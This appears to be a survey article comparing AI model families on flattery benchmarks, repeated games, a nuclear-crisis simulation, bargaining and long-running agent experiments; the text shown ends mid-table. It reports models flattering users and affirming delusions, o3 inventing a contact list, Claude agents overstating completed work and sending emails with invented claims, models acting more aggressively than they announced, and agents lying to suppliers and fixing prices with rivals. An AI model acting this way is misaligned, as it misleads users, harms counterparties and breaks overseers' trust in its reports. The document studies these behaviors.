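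That is good agreement, but the sample is small. A majority verdict needs more than one reviewer, and only 36 conversations had that. If the figure covers just those, it means 30 out of 36, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. The outside experts reviewed conversations with an earlier set of models, so their verdicts can't show whether the judge was fair to each family in the final results.

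The outside experts often disagreed with one another. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 44% of the time on whether a model had supported a learner step by step, and 73% of the time on whether it had corrected a user's false sense of intimacy. Some questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful. A more accurate judge wouldn't resolve that objection, because it is about the criterion itself.

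The criteria for whether models intrude on a user's planning look faulty, because all ten models failed on every harmful behavior in every conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say the criteria and verdicts need checking before anyone treats this as a real weakness. The uniform result also doesn't distinguish the model families.

### What counts as flattery

The simplest tests of flattery use questions with a known answer. The user states a false belief, and the model flatters if it agrees. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) applies three kinds of pressure: doubt about the model's answer, an appeal to authority, and an explicit wrong suggestion. It also tests whether the model accepts correct suggestions. Without this check, a model that never changed its answer would look immune to flattery, even though it would also ignore users who were right.

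Cheng and colleagues argue that these tests miss most everyday flattery. Someone who asks how to deal with a difficult coworker hasn't stated a belief that can be checked, but a model can still flatter them by assuming that the coworker is the problem. Their framework, ELEPHANT, draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. In this framework, a model flatters users when it protects their face to excess, either by approving of them or by not imposing on or correcting them.

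ELEPHANT measures five behaviors:

- Emotional validation, as in the reply about unanswered texts.
- Moral endorsement, or telling users they did nothing wrong when other people think they did.
- Indirect language, such as hedged suggestions instead of plain advice.
- Indirect action, such as recommending breathing exercises to someone who may need to leave a relationship.
- Accepting the framing of a question when it deserves a challenge.

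To test for moral endorsement, the researchers used 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On half of the posts, the top comment said the poster was in the wrong. One poster had left bags of trash hanging on a branch because a park had no bins. The top comment blamed them, while GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the eight models cleared 42% of the posters whom the top comment had blamed, with a range from 18% to 65%.

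Moral endorsement is the most convincing of the five measures because it has an outside standard, even if that standard is only a Reddit comment. The others compare models' replies with human replies, which Cheng and colleagues don't treat as correct answers. Models used indirect language 87% of the time and people 20%, but strangers giving advice online may be too blunt.

*Syco-bench* tests separately whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position towards the user's, rates an idea more highly when the user claims it as their own, and plays along with delusions. A model might do one of these and not another, so a single flattery score may hide important differences.

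*Spiral-Bench*, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, tests how strongly models reinforce users' delusions. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes 30 conversations of 20 turns each, in which the model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who may chase conspiracy theories or wild ideas. A judge model counts protective behavior, such as pushing back or calming the user down, and risky behavior. Risky behavior includes flattery, harmful advice and claims to be conscious, according to the project's description. The result is a broad safety score, so a model can lose points for reasons other than flattery.

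### Which models flatter most

How a model ranks for flattery depends on the test. In ELEPHANT, Gemini 1.5 Flash flattered least overall. Cheng and colleagues point out that Fanous and colleagues, who tested agreement with stated beliefs, had ranked the same model as the most flattering. Both results can be right, so "Gemini flatters less" would be meaningless without a definition of flattery, even for one version.

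The Decoder reported that when *Spiral-Bench* appeared in August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. A much newer DeepSeek model also came last in ImpactBench in 2026. The two tests have different designs and judges, so together they are better evidence of a weakness in the DeepSeek family than either is alone. But the published results of each test include only one DeepSeek model, and the one in ImpactBench was a Flash version.

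For 2026 models, ImpactBench gives Claude Sonnet 5 a B for avoiding flattery and GPT-5.6 Luna a B−, a very small difference. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists flattery rates from April 2026 for another test on its page *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 68%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both had 53%, and GPT-4o had 34%. Two Llama 4 models differed by 42 points, with Maverick at 58% and Scout at 16%.

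These are secondhand figures from a small sample, so the exact order deserves little weight. But they add to the evidence that versions within a family can differ more than families do. They also show less flattery in GPT-4o than in GPT-5.2, whereas Surge AI's raters found more excessive flattery in GPT-4o than in GPT-5. The two comparisons used different versions and conversations, and presumably different definitions of flattery.

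### Whether warmer models flatter more

Existing models differ in much more than warmth, so comparing them can't settle this question. Ibrahim and colleagues instead made warm copies of five models: two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o. They had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with the original.

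The warm copies made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after controlling for differences between models and tasks. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's summary are well above these averages, so the smaller figures better represent the typical effect.

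When the researchers then added a wrong belief to the questions, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points. It was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that it is a sphere, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees that it is flat. Even without a stated belief, sadness widened the gap to 11.9 points.

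Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible:

- Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- Three models trained on cold, direct versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better.

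The cold-training result is the strongest of these, because it shows that retraining of this kind doesn't always do damage. But it doesn't separate warmth from the other traits trained alongside it. The warm style included "validating language", and a model trained to validate users' feelings may also validate their beliefs. A different training set could teach a model to be kind while correcting people. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, and conclude only that warmth and accuracy may not be independent by default.

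A system prompt that asked for warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect in the two models the researchers tried. When users stated wrong beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama. A company could therefore make its chatbot less reliable just by changing its instructions.

The warmest model family doesn't necessarily flatter most. The experiments compared each model with a warmer copy of itself, and developers can train for accuracy and warmth together. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the models that comforted users least were not the ones that challenged them most. The Mistral models gave the least emotional validation, but Gemini scored lowest on the other behaviors measured with the same advice questions.

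ImpactBench also shows no sign of a tradeoff across families. Models that showed more of the desirable behaviors avoided more of the harmful ones (rank correlation 0.94). This is only indirect evidence, since many of the criteria have nothing to do with warmth, and a judge that rated a model's answers favorably overall could have raised both scores. Still, if supportive models inevitably flattered, one would expect some sign of it across ten models.

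The experimental Llama 4 Maverick was far friendlier than the public version and complimented users far more, which fits the idea that warmth and flattery can rise together within a model family. However, Meta tuned the experimental version to please voters, which could have increased both.

### What simulated users can stand for

Most of these results come from conversations with simulated users rather than people. This lets researchers put every model in the same situation, including situations too dangerous to try on real people, such as a mental health crisis. In ImpactBench, instructions for particular turns made repeated conversations more alike. The share of cases in which two runs differed on whether they covered the planned points fell from 18.9% to 6.1%.

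Ten experts on the research team rated 81.4% of a sample of conversations with the simulated users as somewhat or very realistic, and thought the user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 70.9%. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore warn against reading the failure rates as estimates of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. In a small test, the failure rate was 39.8% with the extra instructions to provoke failures and 35.9% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

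A bigger problem for comparing families is that results can depend on the character the simulated user plays. Claude Sonnet 4 did poorly on *Spiral-Bench* in August 2025. *AI induced psychosis* (2025) reports that the same model did quite well that month in another test with different simulated users. It concludes that Claude was susceptible to the type of character in *Spiral-Bench* but not to the others. A ranking based on one character may therefore reverse with another, so tests need a range of characters.

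Tests that use short conversations may also miss the worst behavior. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is based on real episodes in which chatbot users suffered psychological harm. Harmful responses became substantially more common as the conversation got longer, and larger or newer models were not consistently better. ImpactBench stops after six turns, but someone who depends on a chatbot may have talked to it for months.

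Researchers also need human participants, because simulated users can't show how a chatbot's replies affect people's loneliness, learning or friendships. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's point of view. Participants who got advice about a conflict from a flattering chatbot became less willing to apologize and more convinced that they were right. They also preferred the flattering models to the blunter ones, even when the advice was bad. Researchers therefore can't judge how a chatbot affects users just by asking which one they like best.

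## Repeated games and negotiation

Games let researchers record how a model treats another player without needing a judge, because the rules assign points to every choice. Tests of warmth and flattery, by contrast, depend on a judge's interpretation of what a model wrote. Researchers can also put models from different families in the same game and see which ones cooperate, retaliate or bluff.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

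Most of these studies use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

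Repetition changes this because players can punish each other. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect once and then defects for the rest of the game, a strategy called grim trigger. Let w be the chance that another round follows the current one. Cooperating throughout earns, on average,

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

Defecting from the start earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round:

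5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w)

Cooperation pays at least as well when 3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so

w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

| Chance that the game ends after each round | w | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 |

The threshold shows when the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation, but cooperation isn't the best reply to every partner. Defecting is always better against a partner who moves at random, because nothing you do affects the partner's next move.

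Knowing which round is last undermines the threat of punishment. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so a player who cares only about points defects. That player then has no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

### Tournaments with three chances of ending

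Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with these payoffs and told the models the chance that a match would end after each round. Six of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Gemini model and an OpenAI model. All the players met one another in 276 matches. Strategies that scored well then gained copies and weak ones lost them, and the process ran for five phases. The models wrote an explanation for each of their nearly 32,000 moves.

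These are the shares of moves on which each model cooperated:

| Tournament | Gemini | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10% chance of ending | 63.1% | 80.9% | – |
| The same models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | – |
| The same models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | – |
| The same models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | – |
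| The same models, 10%, with a random player added in each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% | – |
| The same models and Claude 3 Haiku, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted to the length of the game, mostly cooperating while w was above 0.5 and almost never cooperating once w fell to 0.25. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more in the shortest games, and all its copies had disappeared by the third phase, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's grew from 2 to 16. Gemini 1.5 Flash adapted less well. Its cooperation fell by 16 points between the 10% and 25% tournaments, although cooperating with a partner who retaliates still scores higher at 25%.

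Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 95.7% is not. When Gemini made one of its rare cooperative moves in the 75% tournament, it miscalculated the average length of a match as four rounds instead of 1.33. The researchers take this as a sign that the written reasoning affects the move, which is plausible, but one case isn't enough to confirm it.

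To compare playing styles, they calculated a "strategic fingerprint" of four conditional probabilities. P(C|CD), for example, is the probability that a model cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. These are the fingerprints from the tournament with all three companies:

| Previous round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, P(C\|CC) | 99.2% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
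| Only the partner defected, P(C\|CD) | 9.1% | 47.3% | 62.6% |
| Only the model defected, P(C\|DC) | 15.9% | 32.3% | 64.7% |
| Both defected, P(C\|DD) | 15.1% | 16.3% | 39.7% |

All three models nearly always kept cooperating with a cooperative partner. After a betrayal, Claude usually cooperated again, GPT-4o mini did so about half the time, and Gemini rarely did.

A model's fingerprint also depends on its opponents. Against the classic strategies, with the same 10% chance of the game ending, GPT-4o mini cooperated after a betrayal only 15.5% of the time and Gemini 3.4%. GPT-4o mini was more forgiving than Gemini in both tournaments, but its own rate was three times as high in one as in the other. Claude played in only one tournament, so its reputation for forgiveness is based on a single run of a small model from 2024.

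### Earlier experiments

The first comparisons had mixed results. Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-4 did well in repeated two-player games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games where two players with different preferences have to settle on the same option. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. All three cooperated at least as much as people typically do, though they differed substantially from one another.

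*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) examined whether cooperation grows over generations of agents. The agents played the donor game, in which one player gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Players never met the same partner again, but they could see how the recipient had treated others. Each society had 12 agents running on the same model. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The researchers ran five ten-generation simulations per model.

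On average, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer over the generations, societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents gave less and less. But two of the five Claude societies failed to build cooperation. Their first generations gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their resources, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome.

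When Vallinder and Hughes let donors pay to punish a recipient, Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and their societies became poorer. Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters and became somewhat richer. The researchers could not rule out that Claude tends to write a more generous strategy whenever it revises one, regardless of which agents survive.

OpenAI's models cooperated more than Google's in every prisoner's dilemma tournament, but GPT-4o cooperated less than Gemini 1.5 Flash in the donor game. A claim that one model is more cooperative than another therefore needs to specify the game as well as the model versions.

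### The contrasts in newer models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prompts labeled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, and stated the number of rounds, usually ten. The table gives cooperation rates for six of the models:

| Model | Overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
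|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The contrast between trusting OpenAI models and ruthless Gemini models has reversed among the smaller models. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, while it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% in 2.5 Flash and 56.8% in 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline doesn't extend to all newer OpenAI models.

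Defections rose from 49.7% with GPT-4o mini to 93.7% with GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company upgrading from the first model to the second would get one that defects 33 times as often.

The four larger Claude models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while two variants of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the study's design, because a model that answers defection with defection will cooperate less against opponents that defect more. The larger Claude models played only against fixed strategies, with a single trial for each combination, while the Haiku variants also played against other models, including near-constant defectors such as GPT-5 Nano.

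Claude was less forgiving in Affonso's study than in the earlier tournament. Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time after a partner defected. This figure covers every round that followed a partner's defection, whatever the model itself had done. By the same measure, Claude 3 Haiku would have scored between 39.7% and 62.6% in the earlier tournament, so the gap can't be due to different definitions, although it might be due to different opponents. Gemini models punished defection severely in both studies.

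Two model versions appear in both studies, which allows a more direct check. GPT-4o mini cooperated 87.6% of the time in the 10% tournament against classic strategies and 50.3% in Affonso's games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85.2% and 28.5% of the time. GPT-4o mini cooperated more in both, but Gemini's rate differed by 57 points between them. Cooperation rates from different studies therefore can't be compared as if they measured the models' character.

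Claude and Gemini differed most clearly in the tenth round, which the models knew was the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth, compared with the 10–20% that Affonso cites for people. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not apply backward induction. Asking the same model what a player interested only in points should do in round ten would help to distinguish the two explanations.

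Steady cooperation can be self-interested when players expect the game to continue and don't know which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports average cooperation of 89–95% through 15 rounds when players weren't told how many rounds there would be.

The models differed much less in skill than in cooperation. Their coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, and their scores were also fairly similar in games that reward thinking several steps ahead. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection is therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to play games. Llama 3.3 70B's behavior is harder to explain, because it cooperated more often after a partner's defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). According to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), the experiment by Fontana and colleagues had found Llama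 3 markedly more cooperative than people.

### Famous games and new wordings

People have written about the prisoner's dilemma for decades, so a model may have learned the recommended ways to play it. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini justified one cooperative move by citing the record of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. The researchers argue that random players and changing chances of ending made memorized answers less useful. Gemini's switch to defecting when the chance of ending was 75% supports this argument, although textbooks also advise defecting in short games.

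*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a stronger test of recognition. When the options were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models in the study cooperated almost every time, even when the payoffs changed. When the options were renamed Circle and Square, all four models played an unsteady mixture of moves. The names evidently influenced those models more than the payoffs did. Affonso's study used neutral letters, which remove this cue and may partly explain its lower cooperation rates.

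Wording also matters when models plan a whole game in advance. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used four newer models to repeat an experiment by Willis and colleagues. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into programs that played 1,000-round matches. In a simulation that started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, successful types then replaced the others until only one type was left.

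The models wrote their strategies from a prompt in game-theory terms, from a real-world story such as a trade negotiation, or by criticizing and revising their own first draft. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over. If all strategies were equally good, aggressive agents would take over 67% of the time.

| Model | Game theory | Real-world story | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Willis and colleagues) | 66% | 35% | 49% |
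| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Willis and colleagues) | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |

The table suggests that the prompt matters at least as much as the developer, although Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the developer matters most. Changing the prompt moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 47 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 41. With any one prompt, the four newer models were at most 34 points apart. The trend between versions also depends on the prompt. With the game-theory prompt, the newer GPT model produced fewer aggressive takeovers than GPT-4o, but with the story it produced more.

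This experiment measures skill at writing strategies more than a disposition to cooperate or defect, because the researchers told each model which attitude to adopt. With the game-theory prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. Cooperation may therefore have won because the model was bad at writing aggressive strategies. A model could produce this result and still readily defect when it chooses its own moves, as GPT-5 Mini did in Affonso's study.

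Which family looks best can also depend on the game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) compares Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three group dilemmas. As the share of selfish agents grew, Gemini's groups held up best in a game about contributing to a public good, and Claude's did best in one about avoiding a shared disaster. In the third, about sharing a common resource, Gemini's strategies worked in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones.

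### Nuclear crises and Diplomacy

Simple games leave little room for deception, since players can only choose a move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash the roles of leaders in a nuclear crisis. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's action, announced what it intended to do, and privately chose what to do. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

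The wins and losses against rival models changed sharply when the scenario had a deadline:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. When there was a deadline, it escalated late against opponents that had learned to predict restraint, and its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900. Claude's median peak stayed around 850. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed, and each record covers only a handful of games.

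The models also deceived in different ways. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72–75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. Claude's reliability varied with the stakes, which a test with only low stakes would have missed. At low stakes its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at the middle and high levels of escalation most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

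All three models readily threatened to use nuclear weapons. The 95% figure in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats and alerts, not attacks. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 86% of Claude's games, 79% of Gemini's and 64% of GPT-5.2's. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the simulation randomly escalated its choices. None of the models used any of the eight options for making concessions.

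Payne sees striking parallels with the earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments. GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended crises resembles GPT-4o mini's trust, but the two models behaved differently when time was short. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when a match was likely to end immediately, while GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive under a deadline. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini was the model that adapted to the time left.

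Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate, make promises that nobody can enforce, and then move at the same time. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested each model by having it play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small Mistral model. Using the same opponents makes the scores comparable, but the leading model families never faced one another in this test.

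OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 scored highest. With negotiation, o3 led by an insignificant 0.65 points. When the researchers removed all messages, its lead grew to 3.1 points. They suggest that good relations with its neighbors had made o3 less likely to take their territory. If so, o3's score with negotiation reflects its disposition towards allies as well as its skill, and the game without messages better measures skill alone.

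Duffy and colleagues also examined how aggressively four of the models wrote to other players and how reliable they were as diplomatic partners. The models had characteristic styles against similar opponents, but some changed their strategies dramatically against stronger ones, so a style seen in one set of games may not carry over to another. Three rounds of increasingly aggressive prompts also cut the share of Mistral-Small's orders that kept a unit in place from 58.9% to 24.1%. A model may play cautiously under the default prompt only because it lacks the information that attacking is advantageous.

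### Bargaining over a price

In a sale, the surplus is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. If those limits are $100 and $60, the surplus is $40, and a price of $89 gives the seller $29 of it, or 72.5%. Researchers tell each model its own limit, let the two negotiate, and record each model's share of the surplus and how often they fail to agree.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) compares Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded little and captured 72.6% of the surplus, but it had the lowest rate of completed deals, at 91.7%. As a buyer, it made the most aggressive first counter-offer, 40% below the asking price, while DeepSeek-V3 made the mildest, 34% below. GPT-4.1 completed deals at similar rates in both roles, 94.0% and 95.2%.

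Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained quite differently from Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a buyer, Flash conceded more than any other model, got the smallest share of the surplus (24.3%), and finished in an average of 5.72 rounds, compared with 7.07 for Pro.

Models also tend to bargain for longer than theory predicts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models negotiating with each other took about three rounds on average, while perfectly rational players would agree within two whenever a deal could benefit both sides.

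Whether a model reaches a deal can depend on its partner. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), which tested older models, GPT-4o completed more deals with other GPT models than with models from other families in four of five markets. Most of the other models also did better within their own family, especially Gemini. Studies that only pair models from the same family may therefore overstate how often those models reach agreement.

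In Affonso's study, the models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total in bargaining games, with no clear link to how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Being cooperative and being easy to bargain with seem to be separate traits.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave models information about what the other side wanted in negotiations over several issues. The models understood the information but did not reliably use it to get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. A model family may therefore get better prices because it tends to open high rather than because it has a better strategy, and a user could copy that habit in any other model with one line of instructions.

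## Long-running autonomous agents

In the bargaining experiments, each negotiation ended after a few rounds and nothing carried over to the next. A model that runs a business has to handle the consequences of its earlier deals, keep track of which supplier cheated it, and decide what to do when nothing sells. Researchers test this by running models for days, or through a simulated year, then reading the records.

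### Agents and their harnesses

A model working as an agent only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. At each step, the harness sends the model the instructions and a record of events so far. The model replies with an action to take, such as sending an email, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the record.

The record soon becomes too long for the model to read at once. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business described below, a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens per run but can read only about 69,000 at a time, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. The harness has to cut or condense older material, and the model loses whatever it didn't write down.

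Small errors can grow into habits when an agent relies on its own notes. In *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, Tekofsky describes an agent whose notes list 37 interface errors. When it next misses a button, it assumes the interface has failed again and records a 38th. If a person then tells it the interface works, that correction is one line in its notes against 38 complaints. A test of single replies would have recorded the missed click but not the agent's habit of blaming the interface.

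### The AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which the organization AI Digest has models from competing companies work side by side. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews its first nine months, when 19 models pursued 16 goals, such as raising money for charity and selling merchandise. Each agent had its own computer, internet access, a Google workspace and a chat shared with the others. The agents worked two hours every weekday at first and about four by the end, and spent 20 to 80 hours on each goal.

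Tekofsky portrays the Claude models as earnest workhorses. They stayed on task and led on nearly every goal, and Claude Opus 4 made $126 in the merchandise contest while its competitors made about $40. They also exaggerated. Opus 4 said it had completed more than 50 benchmark tests but had done only a fraction of them. Claude agents also tried to send about 300 promotional emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities.

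OpenAI's o3 fabricated information. While planning an event with other agents, it referred to a list of 93 contacts that never existed. The other agents believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours. At other times, o3 ignored the assigned goal and worked on spreadsheets for weeks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks acting as though it was trapped by a broken computer, and published a plea for help. It was actually clicking in the wrong places. Its despondency began with this lack of skill and grew through its notes. After the staff gave it a pep talk, it became hard to discourage. An observer could have judged the same version of the model to be a quitter or persistent, depending on the month.

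Some of these characters disappeared with newer models. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's failures, and Gemini 3 Pro worked through setbacks without distress. But Gemini 3 Pro had its own oddities. For example, when asked to empty its inbox, it archived every email at once.

First impressions also proved unreliable. Tekofsky's earlier article described GPT-5 as free of o3's problems so far, but the later review reports that both models neglected goals in favor of spreadsheets. The earlier article also called Grok 4 bland after one week. AI Digest then retired Grok 4 because it could not use the harness's tools, so the Village offers almost no evidence about Grok's temperament.

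Some of these findings are counts, such as sales, completed tasks, and the results of a search for deception. AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. The search would miss false statements that show no sign of intent, such as those that resulted from o3's tendency to fill gaps with placeholder data and later treat it as real. Other findings are descriptions, such as "earnest" and "despairing", by observers who knew which model they were watching.

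The Village also ran only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same habits, and describes the events as existence proofs rather than controlled measurements.

### A vending machine for a simulated year

Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco, runs *Vending-Bench 2* several times for each model. The benchmark gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine, which costs $2 a day. The agent searches for suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, others go out of business, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the money in the bank after a year, and the instructions include the sentence "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance".

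A slide from an Andon Labs talk, reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), lists about 2,000 turns for a run of the benchmark, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the slide.

Runs of the same model vary a good deal. On the September 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 with a margin of ±$2,094, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 ± $1,181. The $245 gap is far too small to rank the two models. GPT-6 Astra's lead is more convincing, with an average of $15,515 ± $1,074.

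Versions within a model family can differ more than the families do. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The largest gap among these three is about $5,200, half the gap between Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.3, which finished with $35. A judgment that Grok models are bad at business, based on Grok 4.3, would have been wrong a few versions later.

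### Honesty towards suppliers, customers and rivals

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Their emails and private reasoning show how each made its money. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up.

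Claude Opus 5.5 told several lies of this kind. In one run it paid $1.35 for a soda, then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. That supplier matched the false quote. Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another charged $2.45, when the real price was $2.55.

The table summarizes Andon Labs' reports on how models behaved in its business simulations, including the Arena. The entry on GPT-5.6 Sol's price floor comes from a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

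| Model | Deception of suppliers or customers | Price-fixing with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None found | Yes, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Yes, and often proposed it |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | Yes, in all six games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No |
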